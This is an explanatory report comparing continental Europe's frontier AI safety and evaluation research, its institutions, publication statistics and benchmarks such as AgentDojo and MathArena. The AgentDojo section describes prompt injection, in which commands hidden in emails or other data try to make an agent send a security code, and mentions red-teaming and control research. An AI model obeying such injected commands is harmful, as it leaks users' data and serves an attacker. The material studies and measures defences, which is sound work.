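# How continental Europe's research on frontier AI safety and evaluation compares, and which signs of competence count with governments and AI developers

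## What is being measured, and which groups are compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of the research on how these models could cause harm. Universities, government institutes and non-profits do the rest, and continental Europe has a fair number of them: ETH Zurich, several institutes in Tübingen, Germany, the CISPA research centre in Saarbrücken, and two small French non-profits, SaferAI and CeSIA. Their strength matters to European governments, which need people who can judge models sold mostly by American companies and whose judgement those companies will take seriously.

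It helps to assess output, quality, use and standing separately. A group can publish a great deal without affecting anyone outside academia, and a team with few publications can receive an unreleased model because the developer wants its opinion.

### Output, quality, use and standing

Output is how much a group produces. Publication counts, including each country's share of the world's papers, measure output but give a routine paper the same weight as an important one.

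Quality means that the work is correct, new and relevant. Acceptance at a selective conference is some evidence of quality, but judging it requires checking which models the researchers tested, how they tested them, and whether the result is likely to hold for the next model.

Use measures whether people outside a research group draw on its work. For example, a developer uses European work when it runs a European test on its new model, and a government does so when it commissions a study from a European group.

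Standing is how much counterparts rely on a group's technical judgement. A counterpart is a government or developer whose cooperation a European body seeks. One such body is the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The best evidence of standing is something that costs the counterpart money or exposes it to risk, such as a contract or access to a non-public model.

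Developers can use a group's work without the group having any standing with them. Anyone can download a public test set, so a developer can run one from Zurich for years without talking to the people who built it. Sharing an unreleased model is a bigger step, because the developer risks leaks and unwelcome findings. It will give access to people whose findings it wants, or whose government it would rather not refuse. Access is therefore imperfect evidence of competence, since it can reflect a diplomatic tie or an office near San Francisco just as much. Money and computing power are even weaker evidence, because they only limit what a group could do, and a well-equipped group may do little with them.

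Europe's own marks of academic excellence mostly measure output and quality. An obvious example is the label of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine-learning research sites. In April ELLIS (2026) renewed 25 of its sites after reviewing them against six criteria: past achievements and plans, critical mass and scientific excellence, engagement in the network's PhD programme, gender diversity, contribution to the ELLIS society, and joint work with other ELLIS researchers. None of these concerns whether a ministry or developer relies on a site's advice, so the label is decent evidence of academic quality but no evidence either way about standing with governments or developers.

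### Safety research, evaluation and interpretability

Safety researchers look for ways a model could cause harm and ways to prevent it. One example is ASIDE, a conference paper by Egor Zverev and colleagues listed in ELLIS's *Annual Report 2025*. A language model reads everything as one stream of text, so it can mistake a command hidden in an email for one from the user. ASIDE proposes a model architecture that separates instructions from data.

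Evaluation is the systematic testing of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The last of these covers deliberate attacks, in which the tester tries to persuade or trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Much evaluation uses benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. OS-Harm, for instance, tests the safety of models that operate a computer on their own, and its authors include researchers in Lausanne, Tübingen and Finland.

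Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle examined whether language models rely on different internal mechanisms for handling grammar and for using language to carry out tasks. ELLIS lists their paper under its Amsterdam site.

Explainable AI is an older and wider field, and only part of it concerns frontier models. It aims to explain a model's outputs to people, often by marking which parts of an input drove the answer. A recent example, "Pixel-level Certified Explanations", is work on showing, with a mathematical guarantee, which pixels mattered to an image classifier (Angelov, 2026, in *ELSA*, a slide presentation of an EU research network). A regulator may learn nothing about a large language model from careful work of this kind. Shared vocabulary makes such work hard to separate in a database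 from studies of the internal workings of frontier models. A keyword search for "interpretable" would return both those studies and ELLIS's research programme on Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning, whose methods include knowledge graphs and inductive logic programming.

### System cards and outside testers

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. The developer runs most of these tests itself, but some are run by independent bodies called third-party evaluators. The most valuable third-party tests are done before release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. Typically, the developer gives the evaluator access to a candidate model for a limited time, sometimes with certain safeguards switched off. The evaluator runs its tests and reports back, and the developer then decides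 whether to release the model and how much of the report to publish.

System cards are imperfect evidence of European influence because developers write them. A developer may leave out a group that tested the model, or name one that had very little time to test it. If a benchmark appears in a card, that is good evidence of its use, while naming an evaluator is evidence of the evaluator's standing. That evidence is better if the evaluator worked on the model before release.

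### Where the boundary of Europe falls

In this comparison, continental Europe means the EU states, Switzerland and Norway, but not the United Kingdom. Figures for the EU alone understate the continent's research because they leave out Switzerland, and with it ETH Zurich and its sister university EPFL in Lausanne. Figures for "Europe" often overstate it because many datasets include the UK, and with it Oxford, Cambridge and the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose models the European groups want to test.

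The networks also include sites outside continental Europe as defined here. ELLIS's web page on its sites lists 49 units, one associate unit and two institutes in 21 countries. Its 2025 report gives membership figures for British units in Cambridge, Edinburgh and London, and for Israeli units in Haifa and Tel Aviv. Those five had 89 of the 763 researchers who belonged to an ELLIS site, or nearly 12%. The 89 do not include researchers at the units in Oxford and Manchester or the associate unit in Lviv, Ukraine. One paper in the report, on finding and removing harmful neurons in language models, has two ELLIS affiliations, Tel Aviv and Edinburgh. A count of ELLIS output would credit that paper to a European network, although neither site is in continental Europe.

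Joint papers also raise the problem of how to share credit. Full counting credits a paper once to every country or institution among its authors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Fractional counting divides the credit for one paper among its authors or institutions. OS-Harm, for example, has seven authors, of whom ELLIS places one in Tübingen, one in Lausanne and one in Finland. Germany gets credit for a whole paper under full counting, but only a seventh of one under fractional counting by author. ELLIS also lists the paper twice, as a preprint under Lausanne and as a conference paper under Tübingen, so adding up the site lists would count it twice.

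### The universities and research institutes

ETH Zurich is a federal university, and the Swiss Confederation pays most of its budget. The ETH AI Center brings together the university's AI researchers and also serves as Zurich's ELLIS unit, which had 27 members in 2025, with Andreas Krause as director. The unit's stated fields are broad and include the foundations of AI, applications, trustworthy AI and work with industry. ETH is very large and research on frontier models is only one part of its work, so figures for the whole university are a poor measure of that research.

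Tübingen has three institutions that share people and buildings. The University of Tübingen is a public university of the state of Baden-Württemberg. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which dates from 2011 and has a second campus in Stuttgart, belongs to the Max Planck Society, Germany's publicly funded organisation for basic research. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen was founded in 2023 and has private funding. According to ELLIS, the Hector foundation committed 100 million euros over ten years. The institute had 13 members in 2025, and "AI Safety & Alignment" was one of its dozen research areas, which also included automated machine learning and applied mathematics.

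Outsiders understandably find these three hard to tell apart. Bernhard Schölkopf directs the ELLIS Institute, co-directs the separate ELLIS unit in the town, and also works at the Max Planck Institute. A ranking by institution can split his papers among them or credit each one in full, but either way it doesn't show that they are in practice one research community.

CISPA, the Helmholtz Center for Information Security, is a national research centre in Saarbrücken. It belongs to the Helmholtz Association, whose centres get most of their basic funding from the German federal government and a smaller part from the state where they are located. CISPA specialises in computer security, so its researchers tend to approach an AI model as they would any other system that somebody will try to break into.

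### Two networks: ELLIS and ELSA

ELLIS was founded in December 2018, after an open letter warned European governments that the continent was falling behind the United States and China. It does not employ researchers in the way a university does. An ELLIS unit brings together researchers who already work at universities and institutes in the same location. An ELLIS institute is a larger, independent centre that needs long-term support from a national government. There are two, in Tübingen and Finland. In 2025 ELLIS had 1,942 members, about 60% of whom did not belong to any site.

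Because of this structure, the network can grow without immediately adding to the number of safety researchers in Europe. ELLIS announced seven new units in May 2026 (date from the University of Würzburg's *Franconian center for AI research established*, 2026). Two of them, Czechia and Denmark, enlarged existing units in Prague and Copenhagen. The Franconia unit joins five Bavarian universities whose researchers were at work long before. Such an expansion connects researchers and gives them a shared label, and may later lead to some joint papers.

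ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is an EU-funded project that builds on ELLIS and is coordinated by Mario Fritz of CISPA. Its term ran from September 2022 to August 2026, including a one-year extension. The 26 founding members were research institutions and companies from eight countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Angelov, who leads one of the work packages, is a professor at Lancaster University in England. According to CISPA's *15 research institutions and universities join “ELSA”* (2025), fifteen more members from eleven ELLIS units joined in 2025. ELLIS puts the same expansion at 17 members from 12 units, and ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* gives a total of 21 ELLIS units and 47 network partners, so the network's size depends on which organizations are counted as members.

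The word "safe" in ELSA's name covers more than frontier AI. ELLIS Freiburg sets out three grand challenges. One is robustness, meaning systems with provable guarantees against inputs that an attacker has altered or that differ from the training data. Another is collaborative learning that protects the privacy of each party's data, and the last is human oversight. The project tests its methods in six areas of application:

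- genome medicine
- perception for self-driving cars
- robots that learn from human demonstration
- detection of deepfakes and other disinformation
- detection of malware
- question answering over sensitive documents

Most of ELSA's programme would make sense without large language models, which were added later. ELLIS says the extra year would let ELSA address the rise of these models and the EU AI Act. ELSA is good evidence that Europe has people who understand attacks on machine-learning systems, but one can tell how much of that expertise its members have applied to frontier models only by reading their work.

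### The two French non-profits

SaferAI, founded by Siméon Campos, works on risk management: what a developer should measure, what thresholds it should set, and what it should do when it reaches them. According to his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, SaferAI rates how mature the leading AI companies are in managing risk, and Campos is also a technical expert in the international and European standards bodies ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC. SaferAI depends at least partly on donations. On Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, one grantmaker gave it most of a remaining budget of about $125,000, while noting that they were not claiming it was the best project available.

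The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is based in Paris. EffiSciences, a training organisation that Campos had co-founded, set it up in May 2024, according to CeSIA's funding appeal on Manifund. Its launch post, *Announcing CeSIA*, describes technical research, teaching, policy advice and public outreach, and gives a staff of eight. Segerie (2026), the executive director, gives the size of his team as seven in *CV*. The technical work includes BELLS, a project that tests the safeguards around language models. CeSIA cannot match a university's output with so few people spread over so many tasks, and a comparison by number of papers would miss most of what it does.

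### Two comparators outside continental Europe

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. The British government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that mainly studies how far AI systems can carry out long tasks without human help. Developers have given both groups models to test.

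UK AISI and METR suit different comparisons. UK AISI is backed by the British government, so a developer may cooperate with it because of that backing as well as the institute's technical skill. It is the natural comparison for the AI Office and for any national institute that a continental government might build. METR has no state backing and, like SaferAI and CeSIA, no power to compel anyone. If developers open their models to METR but not to the French groups, a lack of official powers cannot explain the difference, and one has to look at staff, money, location and the tests themselves.

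## What publication counts show

The easiest way to compare countries' research is to count their papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University in Washington, counts AI safety papers by country and ranks Germany third, behind the United States and China and just ahead of the United Kingdom. However, ETO defines safety very broadly, and its national figures can't be used to work out a total for continental Europe.

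### How ETO recognises a safety paper

ETO starts from a database of more than 280 million articles, including preprints and working papers as well as journal and conference papers. ETO's *Documentation* for this database explains how the staff built a classifier, a program that marks each article as relevant to AI safety or not. They wrote their own definition of AI safety, which covers robustness, misspecification (giving a system the wrong objective), unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. They then labelled 2,806 articles by hand, based on their titles and abstracts. Other Georgetown researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time.

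To extend these labels to more articles, the staff wrote 83 rules, most of which looked for keywords, text patterns or dates. The rules gave provisional labels to the hand-labelled articles and to 15,000 others about AI, and ETO trained the final classifier on the provisional labels.

ETO then checked the classifier against the hand labels and found a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. About 27 of every 100 articles that the classifier marks as safety research are something else, and it misses about 20 of every 100 real safety articles. The two errors partly cancel out. If the error rates were the same for every country, about 1,890 of Germany's 2,588 articles would be real safety research, and adding those that the classifier missed would bring the German total to about 2,370, 8% less than the published figure. The rates probably vary by country, because countries work on different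 topics. Germany's lead of 117 articles over the UK is much too small to show that it publishes more safety research.

The breadth of the definition matters more than these errors. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists some prominent groups of papers in the field, on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (whether a model can tell that an input is unlike its training data). Researchers can study all of these without using a frontier model. A paper on gender bias in a hiring tool counts as much as one on whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and if a country specialises in explainable AI, all of those papers count as safety research.

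ETO also leaves out articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract, which mostly affects China. European academics in this field publish largely in English, so the rule probably omits little of their work, but it would exclude a technical report written in French or German for a ministry.

### Where Germany, France and Italy stand

The table below gives figures for eight countries from ETO's *ai safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024. "Highly cited" is ETO's category for the articles with the most citations, and the last column shows the share of each country's articles that are highly cited.

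| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
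| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 32.0 | 99 or fewer | 8.5% or less |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% |

France is not among the top ten countries for highly cited articles, so it has at most 99, the count for tenth-placed South Korea. Switzerland is in neither top ten, so it had at most 931 articles, the total for tenth-placed Japan, and at most 99 highly cited ones. Those limits allow for a wide range of output, and a ranking by totals was likely to leave out a country of nine million people, however good its universities are.

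The Technical University of Munich is the only research organisation from continental Europe in the top ten. It has 340 articles with an average of 27.5 citations, the lowest average of the ten. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which comes first, has 646 articles with an average of 90.3. ETH Zurich and the Tübingen institutions are not on the list. Their absence is weak evidence about their work on frontier models, because a large technical university can have hundreds of articles that meet ETO's definition without doing much work on those models. Tübingen is also at a disadvantage because its researchers publish under three separate institutions, which ETO's database doesn't group together.

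The only European company in the top ten of ETO's list is the German engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93 articles and an average of 59.6 citations. Bosch makes car parts, so it has commercial reasons to study how perception systems fail. Such research is useful for safety, but it would not help the AI Office much in judging a new language model.

### Is German work cited less?

Average citations per article are a poor basis for comparing countries. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so ASPI, an Australian think tank that ranks countries in critical technologies, compares only papers of a similar age. German output grew twice as fast as American output between 2019 and 2024, so the typical German article is probably younger. A few famous papers can also raise an average considerably.

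The share of highly cited articles avoids most of this. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the tool that contains these tables, defines highly cited articles as the 10% with the most citations in each year, so a 2023 article is compared only with others from 2023. The published figures fit this definition. ETO gives the American share of all safety articles as 21%, which implies a world total of about 56,000. It gives the American share of highly cited articles as 30%, which implies about 5,500 worldwide, roughly a tenth of all safety articles.

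If every country's work attracted the same attention, each would have about 10% of its articles in the top tenth. Germany has 264 out of 2,588, or 10.2%, so it is about average. Italy is slightly below average, France is somewhat further below, and the UK, China and the United States are above average.

Germany is average for the whole database but below average for a leading country, since five of the other seven countries in the table do better. The seven countries in the table with exact figures, together with India, have 12.7% of their articles in the top tenth. The group can be above 10% for two reasons. First, many articles in the database have no recorded country, and these seem to receive fewer citations. The shares of the ten largest countries add up to only 57% of all articles, whereas the shares of the ten leading countries for highly cited work add up to 74% of that work. Second,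 a paper by an international team counts once for each country involved, and such papers tend to receive more citations.

German research looks neither weak nor outstanding on this evidence. But citations only reflect interest from other researchers, and a test that a government relies on may receive very few.

### From national figures to a European one

Adding up the shares for Germany, France and Italy, plus an estimate for the smaller countries, would not give a correct total for continental Europe, because ETO uses full counting.

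Suppose there are three papers. The first has two authors in Munich and one in Paris, the second has one author in Zurich and one in Berkeley, and the third has one author in Milan and one in Oxford. Full counting credits Germany, France, Switzerland and Italy with one paper each, which adds up to four although there are only three papers. Fractional counting by author credits continental Europe with all of the first paper and half of each of the others, which adds up to two.

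ETO's table has the same problem. The German, French and Italian totals add up to 4,794, but the number of different papers could be as low as 2,588 if every French and Italian paper had a German co-author. The real number is surely closer to the top of that range, but how close can't be worked out from the national totals. That would require subtracting the papers that each pair of countries shares and adding back those that all three share. Continental Europe, as defined here, has 29 countries, so the only practical way is to go back to the individual papers and count each one once.

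*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) covers AI research as a whole and uses fractional shares, which add up to 100%. The 27 EU countries produced 12.4% of the world's AI papers in 2025, down from 29.5% in 2000. The United States produced 12.0% in 2025, China 35.9% and Germany 2.8%. The gap between Germany's 2.8% here and its 5% in ETO's table is not evidence that Germans specialise in safety, because ETO uses full counting, which gives higher figures to any country whose researchers often work with foreigners.

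Full counting measures how many papers had some European involvement, while fractional counting is better for estimating how much of the work Europeans did. NCSES's *Publications Output*, the US government's statistical report on scientific papers, uses both.

ETO has published regional figures for Europe in two blog posts. Authors in Europe contributed to 19% of safety articles in 2017–2022 and 18% in 2018–2023. Their share of highly cited articles was 15% in the earlier period and 17% in the later one, a difference that ETO considers too small to read much into. These figures count each paper once, but the posts do not define Europe, and the region presumably includes the UK. Subtracting the British share would not give a figure for continental Europe, because it would also remove every paper that British and continental researchers wrote together.

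### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

Figures from different editions of ETO's data are not directly comparable. The American share was 40% for 2017–2022, 30% for 2018–2023 in *Still a drop in the bucket*, and 21% for 2019–2024 in the current table. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that the United States had lost almost half its share of the field in two years, which would make Europe look much stronger by comparison.

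The fall in the American share from 30% to 21% cannot be only a real decline. ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, and 30% of those is about 13,500. The table for 2019–2024 shows only 11,829 American articles. The periods differ only in that the later one replaces 2018 with 2024, when American researchers were publishing much more, so the American total would have risen if the underlying data had not changed.

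The likely explanation is that ETO rebuilt its database in October 2025. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for linking authors to institutions and countries, and says the corrections lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications, but it found that this loss was fairly even across regions, so the corrected affiliations seem the likelier cause. ETO does not break down the change for AI safety, so outsiders cannot be certain.

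The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, came before this rebuild. At least part of it may be real, since American articles rose only from about 12,000 to 13,500 while the world total rose by half. Germany and the UK also changed places between the two most recent editions, and here too it is impossible to tell how much of the change is due to the researchers and how much to the database.

### A narrower count: three machine-learning conferences

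ETO's definition takes in so much that a stricter count is a useful check. In 2026 a team of researchers classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS 2026 has yet to take place, so the figures for that year cover only the other two. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

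- AI safety, in the sense of risks from frontier models and from misaligned ones, which pursue aims their developers did not intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%. Much of what ETO counts as safety research would instead fall under truthfulness and explainable AI or under ethics and fairness. The three conferences also accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. For 2019–2024, the period ETO's table covers, the team found 585 safety papers, while ETO's figures imply about 56,000. ETO's table lists more articles for Germany alone than the team found worldwide in eight years.

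The conference figures also show how quickly ETO's table has become dated. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, after ETO's period ends. A European group that began serious work on frontier models in 2024 would hardly appear in ETO's data. ETO also warns that a substantial number of papers may be missing from the latest two years it covers.

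The team then divided the safety papers into 17 topics. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Just 55 papers, about 2% of the total, concern the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Three are about biological risks, and nine are about control, which means keeping a model safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm.

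Fifty-five papers worldwide is very few, given how much governments and developers care about dangerous capabilities. The number is low partly because testers often publish their results in reports or system cards, and some do not publish them at all. With so few papers, five or six from one European university would be a large share of the conference literature but too few to notice in any national total.

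This classification also has weaknesses. The language model used only titles and abstracts. The team has published the reasoning for every paper, but the summary gives no error rate to compare with ETO's. The classification covers no workshop papers. It also covers no computer-security conferences, which is a serious gap for a centre like CISPA. It would be unwise to treat the 2,328 papers it identified as the whole of serious safety research.

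### What a European share would take

The conference team has put its data and code online, along with a website where anyone can search the papers by topic and year. However, the published results do not break the papers down by country, and the website's authorship charts cover selected organisations and funders, so neither gives Europe's share.

Somebody could still calculate one, because each entry links to the paper's own page. They would have to collect every author's institution for the 2,328 papers, assign each institution to a country as of the paper's date, and count every paper with at least one author in the EU, Switzerland or Norway. A second calculation should divide each paper among its authors, to see whether Europeans led the work or merely took part in it. Some cases would need a decision by hand, because Google, for example, has a research office in Zurich, and an author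 there who lists only "Google" could easily be counted as American.

ETO's own data offer another way to count safety papers. ETO's *Documentation* for its "overlay" describes a free dataset that labels papers in OpenAlex, an open database of research. CSET (2025), the Georgetown centre behind ETO, published one version in October 2025. For each paper, the dataset records whether the classifier marked it as relevant to AI safety and, separately, whether it concerns large language models. OpenAlex lists the authors' institutions. One could combine the two to count every safety paper with a continental European author exactly once, then keep only the papers on language models. This second step would remove much of the older work on fairness and image recognition, so the result would be closer to frontier AI than any national figure ETO publishes now.

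Such a calculation would still overstate Europe's share somewhat, because OpenAlex leaves out work that companies publish only on their own websites. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' sites. When American developers' papers are missing from the total, everyone else's share goes up.

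The lists that European networks keep of their own papers are no substitute for a count of continental Europe's safety papers. ELLIS's web page *ICLR 2025*, which now covers the 2026 conference, lists papers by the network's members and PhD students. ELLIS finds the members by matching names, which it says causes occasional errors. The lists cover all of machine learning, and picking out the safety papers would still not give a figure for the continent, because ELLIS also has members in Britain and Israel.

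### How a choice of institutions can hide Europe

Many studies of AI safety research start from a list of institutions, so a European group that isn't on the list can't appear in the results. Strauss and his co-authors compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They found that a handful of companies dominate research on AI governance, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

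That is a fair comparison between those companies and those universities, but it cannot show that Europe contributes little. A paper from ETH Zurich enters the sample only if one of its authors works at one of the eleven institutions. Even then, the study uses fractional counting, which credits each institution only for its own authors. If one person in Zurich writes a paper with three at Stanford, Stanford gets three-quarters of the credit and the remaining quarter is not counted. This adjustment shrinks the sample by around two-fifths, and much of the reduction presumably comes from excluding the work of co-authors elsewhere, some of them in Europe.

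A longer list can have the same gap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Its safety half covers 1,780 papers, drawn from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The list of organisations includes the main American developers, METR, UK AISI and several groups in Oxford, Cambridge and London. From continental Europe it includes the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, but not ETH Zurich, the Tübingen institutes, ELLIS, CISPA, SaferAI or CeSIA.

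Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to map the problems that the two fields work on, and the list may be adequate for that. Papers from Zurich or Tübingen could also enter through the peer-reviewed collection or under the name of an individual researcher. But the list can't be used to rank institutions, because they added preprints for the 35 laboratories and not for ETH Zurich. They chose the laboratories from earlier surveys of the field, so any group those surveys missed was likely to be missing again.

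The conference classification has a similar problem in its analysis of who writes the papers. The team searched about 2,300 safety papers for links to a selected set of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a link in about 600. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, led the most papers with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, whether or not it led the work, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

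This leaves about 1,700 papers with no link to any organisation on the list. Their share is growing, and in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers the team could search had such a link. Most of the field's growth is coming from people outside the dedicated safety organisations, many of whom presumably work at ordinary universities. If continental Europe has a substantial share of recent safety research, it is probably among these papers, which a ranking of well-known safety organisations would leave out.

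### Reports, private tests and people who move

All these counts include only published papers. ETO covers only public research and says it cannot tell how much company and military work remains hidden. It also advises against using its figures alone to decide which countries are ahead. For small non-profits, the main problem is that databases of academic articles miss other kinds of publication. SaferAI can rate a company's risk management or help write a technical standard without adding to the counts.

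Publication counts can also mislead when researchers change jobs. ETO credits a paper to the institution where the author worked at the time. If a researcher writes ten papers in Zurich and then joins a developer in San Francisco, the ten papers still count for Switzerland. This correctly records where the work was done, but a government looking for experts to consult next month needs a list of current staff, because a total for 2019–2024 may be badly out of date.

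Private testing is probably the most important work that publication counts miss when they are used to judge a team's standing. A developer that asks a European team to attack an unreleased model may well insist on confidentiality. The work then adds nothing to the team's publication count, even though it shows that the developer values the team's judgement.

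## Evaluation research at ETH Zurich, Tübingen and other universities

To judge whether researchers in Zurich or Tübingen could test a frontier model well, a ministry has to look at the tests they have built rather than count their publications. Four benchmarks and a mathematical result on how far AI models can replace human graders give a good idea of the range of work in the two cities. All five are strong on method, but only one, a benchmark from Tübingen, measures a capability that could be dangerous in itself.

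### Agents that read hostile instructions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account or a bank's website, to carry out tasks. Strangers can hide commands in the text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents complete their tasks without obeying such commands. All six authors were at ETH Zurich, and three also worked for the company Invariant Labs.

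AgentDojo simulates four settings, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker's goals. In the office setting, for instance, the user may ask how many appointments are on today's calendar, while the attacker wants the agent to send them a security code. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
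|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace messages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each agent gets three scores:

- the share of the 97 user tasks that it completes when nobody attacks
- the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task under attack, with no harmful side effects
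- the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is met

A single score would be misleading, because an agent that refuses to open any email avoids every attack but is useless. Ordinary code calculates the scores by comparing the simulated inbox or bank account before and after the run. The researchers decided against using a language model as the grader because a hidden command that manipulates the agent might also manipulate the grader.

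In 2024 the models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and a separate program for detecting attacks lowered the success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's, so a low attack success rate is poor evidence that a weak model is secure.

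These scores are for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are no guide to the agents on sale in 2026. The framework has stayed more useful than the scores because anyone can add tasks, attacks and defences to it. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, uses AgentDojo to test a guard model, which checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. It also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Some of the third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent can't do well simply by ignoring every instruction it finds in its data.

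Debenedetti and colleagues expected that stopping stronger attacks would require models that are much better at distinguishing instructions from data. The ASIDE architecture is one attempt to improve this ability. OS-Harm extends the testing to agents that operate a whole computer. This work also suits the expertise of CISPA's security researchers.

### Mathematics problems that no model has seen

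A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. One remedy is to keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check the results. Private benchmarks are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a private benchmark, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes an easier way to avoid testing models on problems they may have seen in training. The team, from ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute at Sofia University in Bulgaria, runs the leading models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. These competitions produce new problems every year, and the organisers already check that the problems are original. If a developer released a model after the competition took place, the public leaderboard shows a warning next to the model's score.

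For problems with a single final answer, a program converts the model's answer into a mathematical expression and checks whether it equals the correct one, so a fraction and the equivalent decimal both count. A language model checks the answer separately, and a person looks at any case where the two disagree. Proofs are harder to grade, so two human experts marked each one without knowing which model wrote it.

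By the 2025 version of the paper, the team had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, for about $2,000 in fees to the companies that run the models. GPT-5 came first, averaging 91.3% on four final-answer competitions. On the two for which the team had human results, AIME and HMMT, the top 1% of participants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. The models were much worse at proofs, and the best scored slightly below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The team also found strong signs that models had seen the 2024 AIME problems, which many developers had used to demonstrate their models' reasoning.

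The scores are a year old, and developers have since replaced most of these models. Even at the time, small differences between models' scores meant little. Each model attempts the 30 problems in AIME 2025 four times, giving 120 answers. For a model that gets 90% right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 120), or about 2.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is roughly 5 points either way. The gap between GPT-5's 95.0% and Grok 4's 90.8% could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty about how a model would do on new problems is larger still, because four attempts at the same problem are not independent.

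MathArena tests competition mathematics, which is harmless, so it is not a safety test. But its method of using fresh problems is useful to anyone who tests models for a government, because public safety benchmarks can also leak into training data. Hacking contests could supply fresh tasks in the same way, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for biological weapons.

### From the AI Act to test scores

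Most benchmarks aren't tied to any law, and the EU AI Act's requirements are too broad for a tester to apply directly. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to connect benchmarks to the Act.

They began with six ethical principles in the Act:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
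- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

Under each principle, they collected the Act's legal requirements and translated them into technical ones. They marked whether each applies to high-risk systems, all general-purpose models, or only general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. They then looked for existing benchmarks for each technical requirement and ran them on 12 models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) puts the number of benchmarks at about 27. One robustness benchmark, the BoolQ Contrast Set, consists of slightly altered yes-or-no questions.

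Some requirements have no usable test. The Act calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", but researchers have no agreed way to measure how explainable a large language model is, and the word "appropriate" sets no threshold. Guldimann and colleagues list such requirements as gaps rather than scoring them.

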